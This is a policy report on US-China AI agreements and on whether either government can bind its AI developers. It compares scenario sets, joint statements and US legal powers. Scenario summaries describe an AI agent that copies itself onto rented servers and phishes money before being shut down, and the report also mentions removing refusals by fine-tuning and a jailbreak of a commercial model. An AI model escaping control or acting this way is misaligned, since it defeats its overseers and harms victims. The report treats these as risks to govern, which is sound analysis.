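# When the United States and China agree on AI principles but cannot bind their AI developers

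## The scenario and the two questions that define it

In one possible future for artificial intelligence (AI), the governments of the United States and China agree on principles but cannot make the people who build and use AI follow them. Suppose the two presidents sign, in good faith, a statement that AI systems able to break into power grids will not be released to the public. A few months later, a California company starts selling such a system because no American law forbids it and its executives think a rival is about to do the same. That same month, an anonymous user downloads a Chinese model, retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to shut down a port. The White House has no legal way to block the company's product, and Beijing cannot take back a file that is already on thousands of private computers.

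The two countries matter more than others here because their companies build the most capable systems. A few private American firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, dominate that work alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Companies that train models at or near the highest current capability are called frontier developers.

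In this scenario, great-power cooperation requires only that the US and Chinese governments state common principles and keep talking, whether or not anything they sign is legally binding. They have already done this. After the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on AI and nuclear weapons, they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human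 control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding.

A president can keep a promise of that sort by giving orders to his generals. A promise about what companies may release is harder to keep because it depends on domestic control, which is a government's ability to make AI developers under its jurisdiction follow a rule.

### Four possible worlds

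People who plan for AI often use scenarios because forecasts have been unreliable. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, points out that experts disagree widely about where AI is going, and that predictions about AI in a 2019 forecasting tournament only narrowly beat chance (another analysis, of different questions, rated the forecasters better). Scenario planners ask how a policy would fare in several possible futures. In one common version, they choose two uncertain features of the world, take two extremes of each, and combine them into a grid of four scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, used such a grid in 2024 for the global governance of AI. Its two features were (1) safety and responsibility and (2) inclusion and access, which gave an ideal world with both, a worst case with neither, and two worlds with only one.

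Two other questions produce the scenario described above. Do the great powers cooperate on AI? And do governments control their own developers?

| | Washington and Beijing cooperate | Washington and Beijing do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Each government controls its developers** | The two agree on limits and their companies keep to them. The remaining worry is that the other government cheats in a secret project of its own. | Each government steers its companies towards national and military ends, and the companies comply. The danger lies in the race. |
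| **Neither government controls its developers** | The two agree on principles, but companies release what they like and anyone can alter a model they have downloaded. | There are no shared rules and no means of enforcing national ones. Each government suspects the other of standing behind every attack. |

The scenario is the lower left cell of the grid. The grid simplifies, since cooperation and control both come in degrees, and one government may have firm control over its developers while the other has almost none. The two questions also leave out other things that matter, such as how fast the systems improve. But adding more questions soon makes the exercise unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues whose fourteen features yield more than fifteen million combinations.

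The grid brings out effects that neither question shows alone. A promise that a government cannot keep may leave relations worse than no promise at all, because a reckless product release by one company then counts as a broken agreement. Government control can also do harm, since governments in the upper right cell have plenty of it and use it to race.

### What control of a developer requires

To enforce a rule such as a ban on releasing powerful models before a government laboratory has tested them, a government needs legal authority, such as a statute that makes an untested release unlawful. It needs information about what developers are doing, which it could get by requiring them to report every large training run when it starts. It needs the power to inspect, so that its own engineers can enter a data centre and test the model instead of relying on the company's summary. It also needs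 a sanction severe enough to deter companies, such as an order to withdraw the product, because a company with billions in revenue can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business.

A government can have some of these and lack the rest. American export rules give Washington legal authority over advanced AI chips, and Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H200 chip to China. Yet The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* mentions cases in which the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China went unpunished. The disclosure plan in that headline would only supply information. Companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on a model from China's Alibaba, would have to say so on their websites but could keep using the model.

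A government may also have a sanction that it is afraid to use. "Silicon Blackmail", one of five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes such a case. By 2029 a few American companies run so much of the economy that their lobbyists need only hint at service disruptions for politicians to soften a regulation. Elections still take place and the statutes remain in force, so on paper the government meets all four requirements.

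### Unable and unwilling

A government that does not control a developer may be unable to do so, because it lacks one of the four requirements, or unwilling, because it has them (or could get them) and chooses to leave the developer alone. The two cases need different remedies. An unable government needs laws, staff and technique, and the other side can help with these. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two countries would work out how to share ways of testing advanced AI systems. Sharing them would help officials who want to test a model but do not know how. It would not sway a government that has no wish to test models, so the other side would have to change that government's incentives, by offering something in return for enforcement or withholding something without it.

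In late 2026, there is evidence that President Trump is unwilling to bind American AI developers. He has declared his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to the VOA article that described his understanding with Xi. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted the same split in September, with American officials discussing limits in private that the president rejected in public. A president with that view may leave a company alone even where a statute would let him act. But his statements do not show whether the government could control its developers if he changed his mind, and a later president might find that it could not.

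A government's inability to bind its AI developers can also result from its earlier unwillingness. Drafting a statute and hiring engineers who can examine a frontier model takes years, so a government that is unwilling to act this year will be unable to act in the next crisis, even if it then wants to.

Other governments find it hard to tell whether a state could not enforce an agreement or chose not to. Suppose again that the Californian company sells its product. Officials in Beijing see a dangerous system on the market and hear an American diplomat express regret that nothing could be done. They don't know what was discussed in Washington before the sale, and they know that a government that had chosen not to act would say the same thing. If the diplomat is telling the truth, this is involuntary non-compliance, in which a government breaks an agreement because it could not control the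 people whose conduct the agreement covered. Beijing might retaliate anyway. It might also make the opposite mistake and wait patiently for a partner that never intended to enforce the agreement.

An outsider can probably best judge a government's willingness to enforce rules by how it acts when it clearly has the means. The unpunished chip smuggling therefore counts against Washington, because the law was in place and the cases were known, although prosecutors may have had reasons outsiders can't see, such as thin evidence.

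### Closed and open-weight models

How much control a government can have over an AI model depends partly on how the developer releases it. A large AI model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model responds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or by connecting their software to the service. The company can therefore watch for abuse, close accounts, make the model refuse more requests overnight or shut it down. A government that controls the company can use these powers to control how everyone uses the model.

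An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machine or a rented one, where the developer cannot see what they do with it, and can train it further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning. Much of this use is ordinary business. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, The Straits Times reported. The Government Office for Science lists several advantages of open-weight models: firms can adapt them cheaply to their own needs, and many outsiders can probe them for faults, including researchers who need the weights to study how a model works. It also warns that fine-tuning can easily remove a developer's safeguards.

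A government can order changes to a closed model at any time, but an order to the developer of an open-weight model only helps before release. After that, the copies keep working even if the developer obeys every instruction, so the government has to deal with each user separately, including users in other countries and users it cannot identify. The anonymous attacker on the port is a user neither government can identify, so it would not help much if American and Chinese officials were both willing to stop the attacker.

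Domestic control can therefore also vary within a single country. A government might have decent control over its three or four largest closed developers and almost none over a model that a foreign company published last spring.

### The nearest published scenarios

Several groups have written detailed sets of AI scenarios, but none builds its set around the two questions in the grid. *The future of AI*, the main page of the Centre for Future Generations study that contains "Silicon Blackmail", sorts its scenarios by the speed of progress and by whether one actor dominates development. Even the long lists of scenario features that Convergence Analysis reviews omit domestic control. The fourteen features in Kilian and colleagues' study include international governance and coordination among companies on safety standards, but not whether a state can make a company obey.

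Of the stories in which the two countries cooperate, "Diplomacy", by Özcan and colleagues, comes closest to this scenario. In 2027 an American company's AI agent, Nova, copies itself onto rented servers and takes in about $140,000, mostly through phishing, before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down. The US and Chinese presidents then set up a hotline. In 2029 a safety-minded American developer announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and the two countries' leaders use the hotline to make a deal. Both countries may continue developing AI internally, but they will restrict their companies from releasing more capable models to the public and ban open-weight models whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

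Özcan and colleagues recognise that enforcement is the weak point of this bargain, but they focus on enforcement between states. Each side fears the other's secret projects. Chips that could report on what a data centre is training are not ready, and inspectors at foreign factories might take bribes. No company defies the ban, and nobody leaks a forbidden model onto the internet. Özcan and colleagues assume that each government can bind its own firms. This is a rather large assumption given the story's earlier chapters, in which the American developer first shows its model to government testers voluntarily and delays the release because its chief executive agrees to. In both of the story's endings, the governments loosen the bargain by choice. In one, they partially relax their bans after researchers make models much harder to trick into misbehaving. In the other, the American company's chief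 executive persuades a new president in 2031 to allow a limited pilot, and Beijing copies the move within days.

Another of their stories, "Decentralised Mayhem", has no great bargain and works more like the scenario. An American company publishes an open-weight agent with safeguards meant to survive tampering. A research collective defeats them within months, altered copies spread, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The United States, the European Union and China then pass matching laws against publishing the weights of large models. These are common rules of a kind, but they come too late to affect the copies already in circulation. Enforcement is patchy, and the leading powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. Governments are thus partly unable and partly unwilling to stop the attacks, and they cooperate very little.

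The UK Government Office for Science's set of scenarios treats global cooperation as one of six critical uncertainties, each scored from one to five, but domestic control of AI developers is not among them. In "Augmented Growth", the scenario with the highest cooperation score, the European Union and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) settle on shared safety standards, while compliance elsewhere is partial and hard to confirm. The US government "uses a range of policy levers" over the leading AI companies. The scenario does not specify which levers, whether they work, or how much control China has over its own developers. It does mention a growing suspicion that certain nations are subverting the standards, which is how it would look to another government if a country tried to comply but could not control its developers.

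The British paper also has no future that combines very wide access to capable models with close cooperation, which is roughly what the scenario in the lower left cell would need. It scores each of its five futures on both. "Open Frontier", where open-weight models nearly match closed ones, gets five for access and two for cooperation, while "Augmented Growth" gets three and five. The paper gives reasons to expect less cooperation as access widens. Cheaper development lets open-source developers compete nearer the frontier, which it links to lower cooperation, and the spread of open models undermines common standards. This may be right in the long run, though the paper declines to say how likely any of its futures is. But wide access and cooperation coincided for a while in the autumn of 2026. Chinese models took the top three places by usage in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI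 models, The Straits Times reported, and Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen the following month.

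## What the leaders' statements promise, and whose conduct they cover

Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI is in four places: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a sentence from a meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima a year later, the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November. None is a treaty, and no court could enforce them. Their wording still matters, because either government will quote it when it thinks the other has broken a promise.

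A reader can work out most of what such a statement commits anyone to by asking who has to act, what they have to do, how strong the verb is, how anyone would check, and whether both governments published the same words. "Will" is more binding than "agreed to", and both are more binding than "encourage". If the published texts differ, each government can deny agreeing to anything that appears only in the other's version.

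The most important question in this scenario is who has to act to keep a promise. A government can keep a promise about its own conduct, such as a promise not to let software launch nuclear missiles, by giving orders to its officials or armed forces. It can keep a promise about developers, such as a promise that no powerful model will go on sale untested, only by getting private companies or individuals to act. If a promise about developers is broken, the government may have been unable to make them comply. A government that breaks a promise about its own conduct has usually chosen to, so the other side can draw firmer conclusions.

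### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The promise requires action from the two leaders and the officers who run their nuclear forces. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons on his own authority, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, so each can determine by order whether a machine may ever make that decision. AI companies are involved only as suppliers. A company may sell software to the Pentagon but cannot put it into a launch procedure without the Pentagon's consent, so no product release by OpenAI or DeepSeek could break the promise.

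The commitment in the Lima statement is narrow. Before a leader decides whether to fire, sensors pick up a possible attack, software helps to judge whether it is real, and staff officers draw up options. The statement covers none of these steps. A president who had only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false alarm, and believed it, would still be exercising human control in the sense of the statement. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further, keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for those that carry it out.

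"Affirmed the need" is also mild wording. It means that the two leaders think something is necessary, but it doesn't commit their forces to doing it. The leaders also made no arrangement for verifying compliance. Few things are as secret as the software in a nuclear command system, and neither side seems at all likely to open it to the other's inspectors.

The two governments published very different accounts of the meeting. The White House listed Biden's concerns about Russia, Taiwan and Chinese cyberattacks, while Beijing emphasized the "red lines" it wanted Washington to respect. But news agencies noted at the time that the Chinese account echoed the American sentence on nuclear weapons. Since the accounts otherwise differ so much, negotiators probably settled that wording beforehand, and neither government can easily disown it.

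The other sentences on AI in the White House account are weaker than the nuclear one, because it is harder to describe what would breach them. The two leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems", which might concern developers, but the text does not specify who should address the risks or how. They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which any government would claim to be doing already.

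### The Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI

A year before Lima, the United States and China had both signed a text about AI companies. At the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in agreeing a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems.

In the declaration, the governments say that developers of such systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. No company signed the declaration, and the governments only "encourage" developers to be open, in whatever way suits the context, about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

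The governments also commit to building domestic policies that match the risks. In the same passage, however, they recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, which removes most of the commitment's force. A signatory that legally requires tests before every release and one that leaves testing to the companies' judgement would both comply with the declaration, and it would be difficult to name a policy that breaks it.

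The qualification probably helps to explain why countries with such different legal systems could sign the same declaration. It also means that even a government with no power over its developers cannot break the Bletchley Declaration, so involuntary non-compliance hardly arises. But this also makes the declaration of little use in the cases that opened this report. If a Californian company sold a system that could break into power grids, Beijing could not point to any line in the declaration that Washington had violated.

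The declaration provides for no inspector or reporting duty, although the signatories agreed to meet again. It was published in a better form than any of the later texts, because all the governments endorsed a single document.

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group made up of the United States, Britain, the European Union and several of their partners met leading AI companies and agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. China was not in this group, so the United States and China did not share the promise that came closest to affecting what developers do.

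### What followed Bletchley

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit, a government body that employs engineers to test advanced models. Of the four things a government needs to control a developer, the institutes help with information and the skill to inspect. They did not bring legal authority or a sanction, because companies gave them access to models by agreement. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the institutes became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

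The institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed a network that first met in San Francisco, a few days after Biden and Xi met in Lima. China was not a member. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research bodies presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The two countries then had organisations that could in principle compare test methods, but no common forum where they regularly did so.

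Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence directed by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on the first edition. The report describes risks and ways to reduce them and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It helps negotiators, who can argue about remedies without first arguing about whether a danger exists, but it places no obligations on developers.

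The United States and China did not sign the same statements at the later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed the ministers' statement, in which governments agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without further safeguards. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China joined about sixty countries in signing a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

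Both governments endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than eighty others. The declaration was voluntary and mainly concerned spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies a few months later, at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill.

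The demands a text places on developers don't reliably predict whether the United States and China will both sign it. The Paris statement placed few demands on companies, but the United States still refused to sign, apparently because it disliked the text's overall direction. China held back from the Seoul statement, which was more specific about dangerous models. Still, neither government has accepted, in any of these joint texts, an obligation to make a particular developer do a particular thing.

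At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI developers promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the original list. No government promised to enforce these commitments, so if a company abandoned its own, it would break a public promise, but its government would not have broken any commitment.

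### The September 2026 texts on a dialogue and an incident channel

After Lima, the two governments held no official talks on AI for well over a year. The last round had taken place in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds a gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast the technology has moved. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement in a single sentence, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

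Officials held the first meeting four months later. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent set up the dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The leaders announced the results at the end of that week.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, in which the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". They also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, which appears beside the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),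 has "AI" in place of "SI" and "in November" in place of "by November". In it, the two sides agreed to establish the dialogue, whereas in the American text they had established it. This last difference matters little, since the first session had already taken place.

These promises are about the governments' own conduct, since their officials have to meet, exchange views and set up a channel. The wording is firmer than at Lima because a channel is either established or not, although no date was set for it. Part of the promise is also unusually easy to check, because anyone who follows the news can find out whether the next exchange took place. It is much harder to tell whether a government has used the channel honestly because, as Berkowitz noted at the time, the two sides had not made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what they would tell each other.

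The officials in charge come from the economic side of both governments. Bessent runs the US Treasury and He Lifeng leads China's trade negotiations, and the commerce ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The two men already meet often, and each wants something from the other on other issues, which are advantages. But neither commands soldiers or runs a body whose main job is to test AI models, so any understanding they reach about armies or developers has to go to someone else in government before it takes effect.

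The September texts cover developers only indirectly. If an AI system escapes from a company's servers, the government can warn the other side only if it finds out, and the company will most likely know first. A promise to pass on warnings therefore covers officials' conduct, but officials depend on companies to keep it. The later section on how a warning would cross the border discusses this problem.

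Bessent wanted the dialogue to deal more directly with the companies. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models "before their release". Such an exchange would not require any company to have its models tested. Trump had set modest expectations for the September talks. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), he wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

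The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Beijing's text, published a day later, kept to "artificial intelligence", and its foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not mention the American term. The choice of term has no practical effect, but the American government reported an agreement that the Chinese government, on the most natural reading of its reply, had not made. Two months later, the question of whether the two sides had agreed arose again over something more important.

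### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding about military AI in several ways. In the version The Straits Times quotes first, the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

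These are three different rules. A warship's defences may fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. A ban on any military decision without a human would seem to forbid this, but a ban on autonomy in major military actions probably would not, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The version about launching operations is looser still. Under it, a general could approve an invasion and let software choose the targets from then on, because a human would have been involved in the launch. Bessent was speaking on television without a prepared text, so it would be unfair to press every word. But there is no text to consult instead, and a Chinese officer who wanted to know what his government had accepted would have to choose among the three.

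A person can be "involved" in a decision without having much control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay in human hands. He said China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents. An officer who approves forty recommended strikes in an hour, with no time to examine any of them, would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions. "Human control", the phrase used in Lima, is a stricter standard than "involved", but it applies to far fewer decisions.

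Chinese accounts of the meeting differ. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official news agency, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports the same remark. Neither article mentions military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so his remark in Shenzhen was not evidence of a new commitment.

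The two versions cover different people. Bessent described a rule for armed forces, which a president can impose by order. Xi spoke about AI in general. Taken literally, his statement would also require a government to keep its companies' products under human control, which makes it a promise about developers. He said the two countries should do this but did not say how. Xi may have agreed to the military rule in person, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more definite. The White House's September claim about the name "super intelligence" makes the second explanation easier to believe, though one episode over a word is weak evidence.

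Trump's comments add to the uncertainty. After the summit, he said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders want regulations. Two months earlier, he had claimed both wanted to leave things as they were. Guardrails or regulations would presumably apply to companies, but he did not say what they would require or how they fit with his stated opposition to controlling the technology.

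Trump and Xi did publish a common text that day, a short declaration on peace that they issued with Russian President Vladimir Putin when the three met. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points, the last of which reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons. The White House published the American version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

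A private understanding between two of the three leaders would not necessarily belong in such a document. But the paragraph on nuclear war was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence, which two of the three governments had already accepted. Perhaps Russia objected, or perhaps nobody proposed it. Either way, officials agreed a joint text in Shenzhen when their leaders wanted one, so they had an opportunity to put an AI understanding in writing but did not. They may have another opportunity in December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time, at the G20 summit in Miami.

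### Did Lima cost anything, and did it lead anywhere?

There is a good case that Biden and Xi gave up nothing in Lima and that their joint statement recorded what both countries were going to do anyway. The Pentagon already required more human involvement than the statement did. China's leaders keep tight personal control over their nuclear weapons and had no evident reason to let a computer decide whether to use them. Neither side had to cancel a programme, admit an inspector or tell the other anything about its systems. The two governments did not officially discuss AI again until 2026.

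One can also argue that the sentence was worth having. The United States, Britain and France had already declared that humans would keep control over nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China had not done so before Lima. Once its leader had accepted the principle, other governments could quote it back to him, and a Chinese or American officer asked to automate part of the launch process could point to a statement by his own president. Future negotiators could also try to extend the rule from nuclear weapons to other uses of force.

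An older sentence about nuclear weapons helps to weigh the two views. In Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later they welcomed an agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). They also signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, with inspections. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. Croucher notes that Russia invaded Ukraine fifty-two days later and began hinting at the use of nuclear weapons. The words were the same both times, but in the 1980s officials were also negotiating limits that each side could check, which probably explains the different outcomes much more than the sentence does.

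By that standard, Lima looked like an empty gesture until the autumn of 2026, and it is still too early to say that it has become a norm. Shenzhen is the best evidence that it might. Trump had little regard for Biden's diplomacy, yet his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came home and presented a principle very like Biden's, extended from nuclear weapons to major military operations, as one of the trip's main achievements. But Bessent did not mention Lima in the remarks that Reuters and Bloomberg reported, and the extension appears only in his account. The case that Lima is becoming a norm will be much stronger if the two governments publish a common sentence on military decisions, in Miami or afterwards, and much weaker if Beijing goes on describing only human control of AI in general.

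Even if a norm of this kind were strong, neither government would learn much from it about whether the other could bind its AI developers. Suppose that for ten years no machine in either country decides to use force, and that both sides somehow know this. Beijing would have learned that the American armed forces obey the president's orders, but not whether he could stop a company in California from selling a dangerous product, because the Lima statement did not test that. Leaders' records on military AI would therefore not show that they can control private developers.

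The table sets the four texts side by side.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act?** | Frontier developers, with governments encouraging them | The two leaders and their nuclear forces | Officials of both governments | Both countries' armed forces, in Bessent's account |
| **What must they do?** | Developers test their models and are open about dangers; governments make policies, which may differ | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Hold talks on risks and benefits; set up a channel for incidents | Keep a human involved, either in any military decision or only in major operations |
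| **How strong is the verb?** | "Encourage" | "Affirmed the need" | "Established" the dialogue (in the Chinese version, agreed on establishing it); "agreed to establish" the channel | "Agreed" that humans "should" be involved |
| **How would anyone check?** | No means of checking, only further summits | No means of checking | The public can see whether talks happen, but not whether warnings are complete | No means of checking |
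| **Did both publish the same words?** | Yes, in one joint text | Separate accounts with the same sentence on nuclear weapons | Nearly; the Chinese version has "AI" for "SI", "in November" for "by November" and a weaker verb for the dialogue | No written text; Chinese accounts have only Xi's general call for human control |
| **Kind of promise** | About developers | About own conduct | About own conduct, though warnings depend on what developers disclose | About own conduct |

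## What the US government can make its AI companies do

If Trump promised Xi that no American company would deploy an AI model able to break into power grids, a federal agency would need legal authority, information, and the power to inspect companies and penalize them to enforce that promise. The Trump administration tried something similar in June 2026, when it forced one company to withdraw two models. That episode is the best evidence of what American law lets the government make AI companies do.

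### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of approved organisations. Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and could use it to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch.

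The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. But this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes.

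The legal basis of the Fable 5 order is open to challenge. When a customer abroad uses a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers cross the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so it had to defend them only briefly.

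Even if the courts accepted the government's reading, export law would be a poor way to keep the promise to Xi. Congress wrote it to keep American technology away from foreigners, but Beijing would want protection from anyone, including Americans, who might use an American model against a Chinese power grid. A company able to check its users' nationality could obey a letter like the one in June and still sell the model to every US citizen. Export controls also do little to prevent a company from training such a model, except by keeping its foreign engineers away from it.

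### Emergency, defence and consumer-protection law

The other federal powers also have gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but it doesn't cover purely domestic sales. It also exempts the exchange of information, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

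The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct the supply of scarce materials. Congress designed it to get goods produced. An aggressive reading of the law might let the president steer computing power away from a dangerous project, but that would be a new use of it.

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the government was punishing a developer for being too cautious. Anthropic sued and kept selling its models to everyone else. Such pressure hurts a company that wants government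 contracts, but it does not make its products illegal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has broad authority to act against deceptive business practices and against unfair ones that are likely to cause people substantial injury. It can also secure strong remedies. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, but the settlement came after years of harm. To keep a new model off the market, the FTC would have to persuade a judge, before anyone had been injured, that the product was likely to injure consumers. The company would argue that its safeguards were adequate.

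None of these laws lets a federal agency block the training or release of a model because it is too dangerous. Trump ruled out creating such a power under the testing scheme in his executive order of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Any binding rule would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes.

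### What Congress might add

A pending bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act, would fill much of the gap. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its strongest provision, which would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would apply to sales to Americans as well as foreigners. But the secretary, who serves the president, would have to make a finding about each model, and a promise to Xi about a whole class of models would need a standing rule.

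The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

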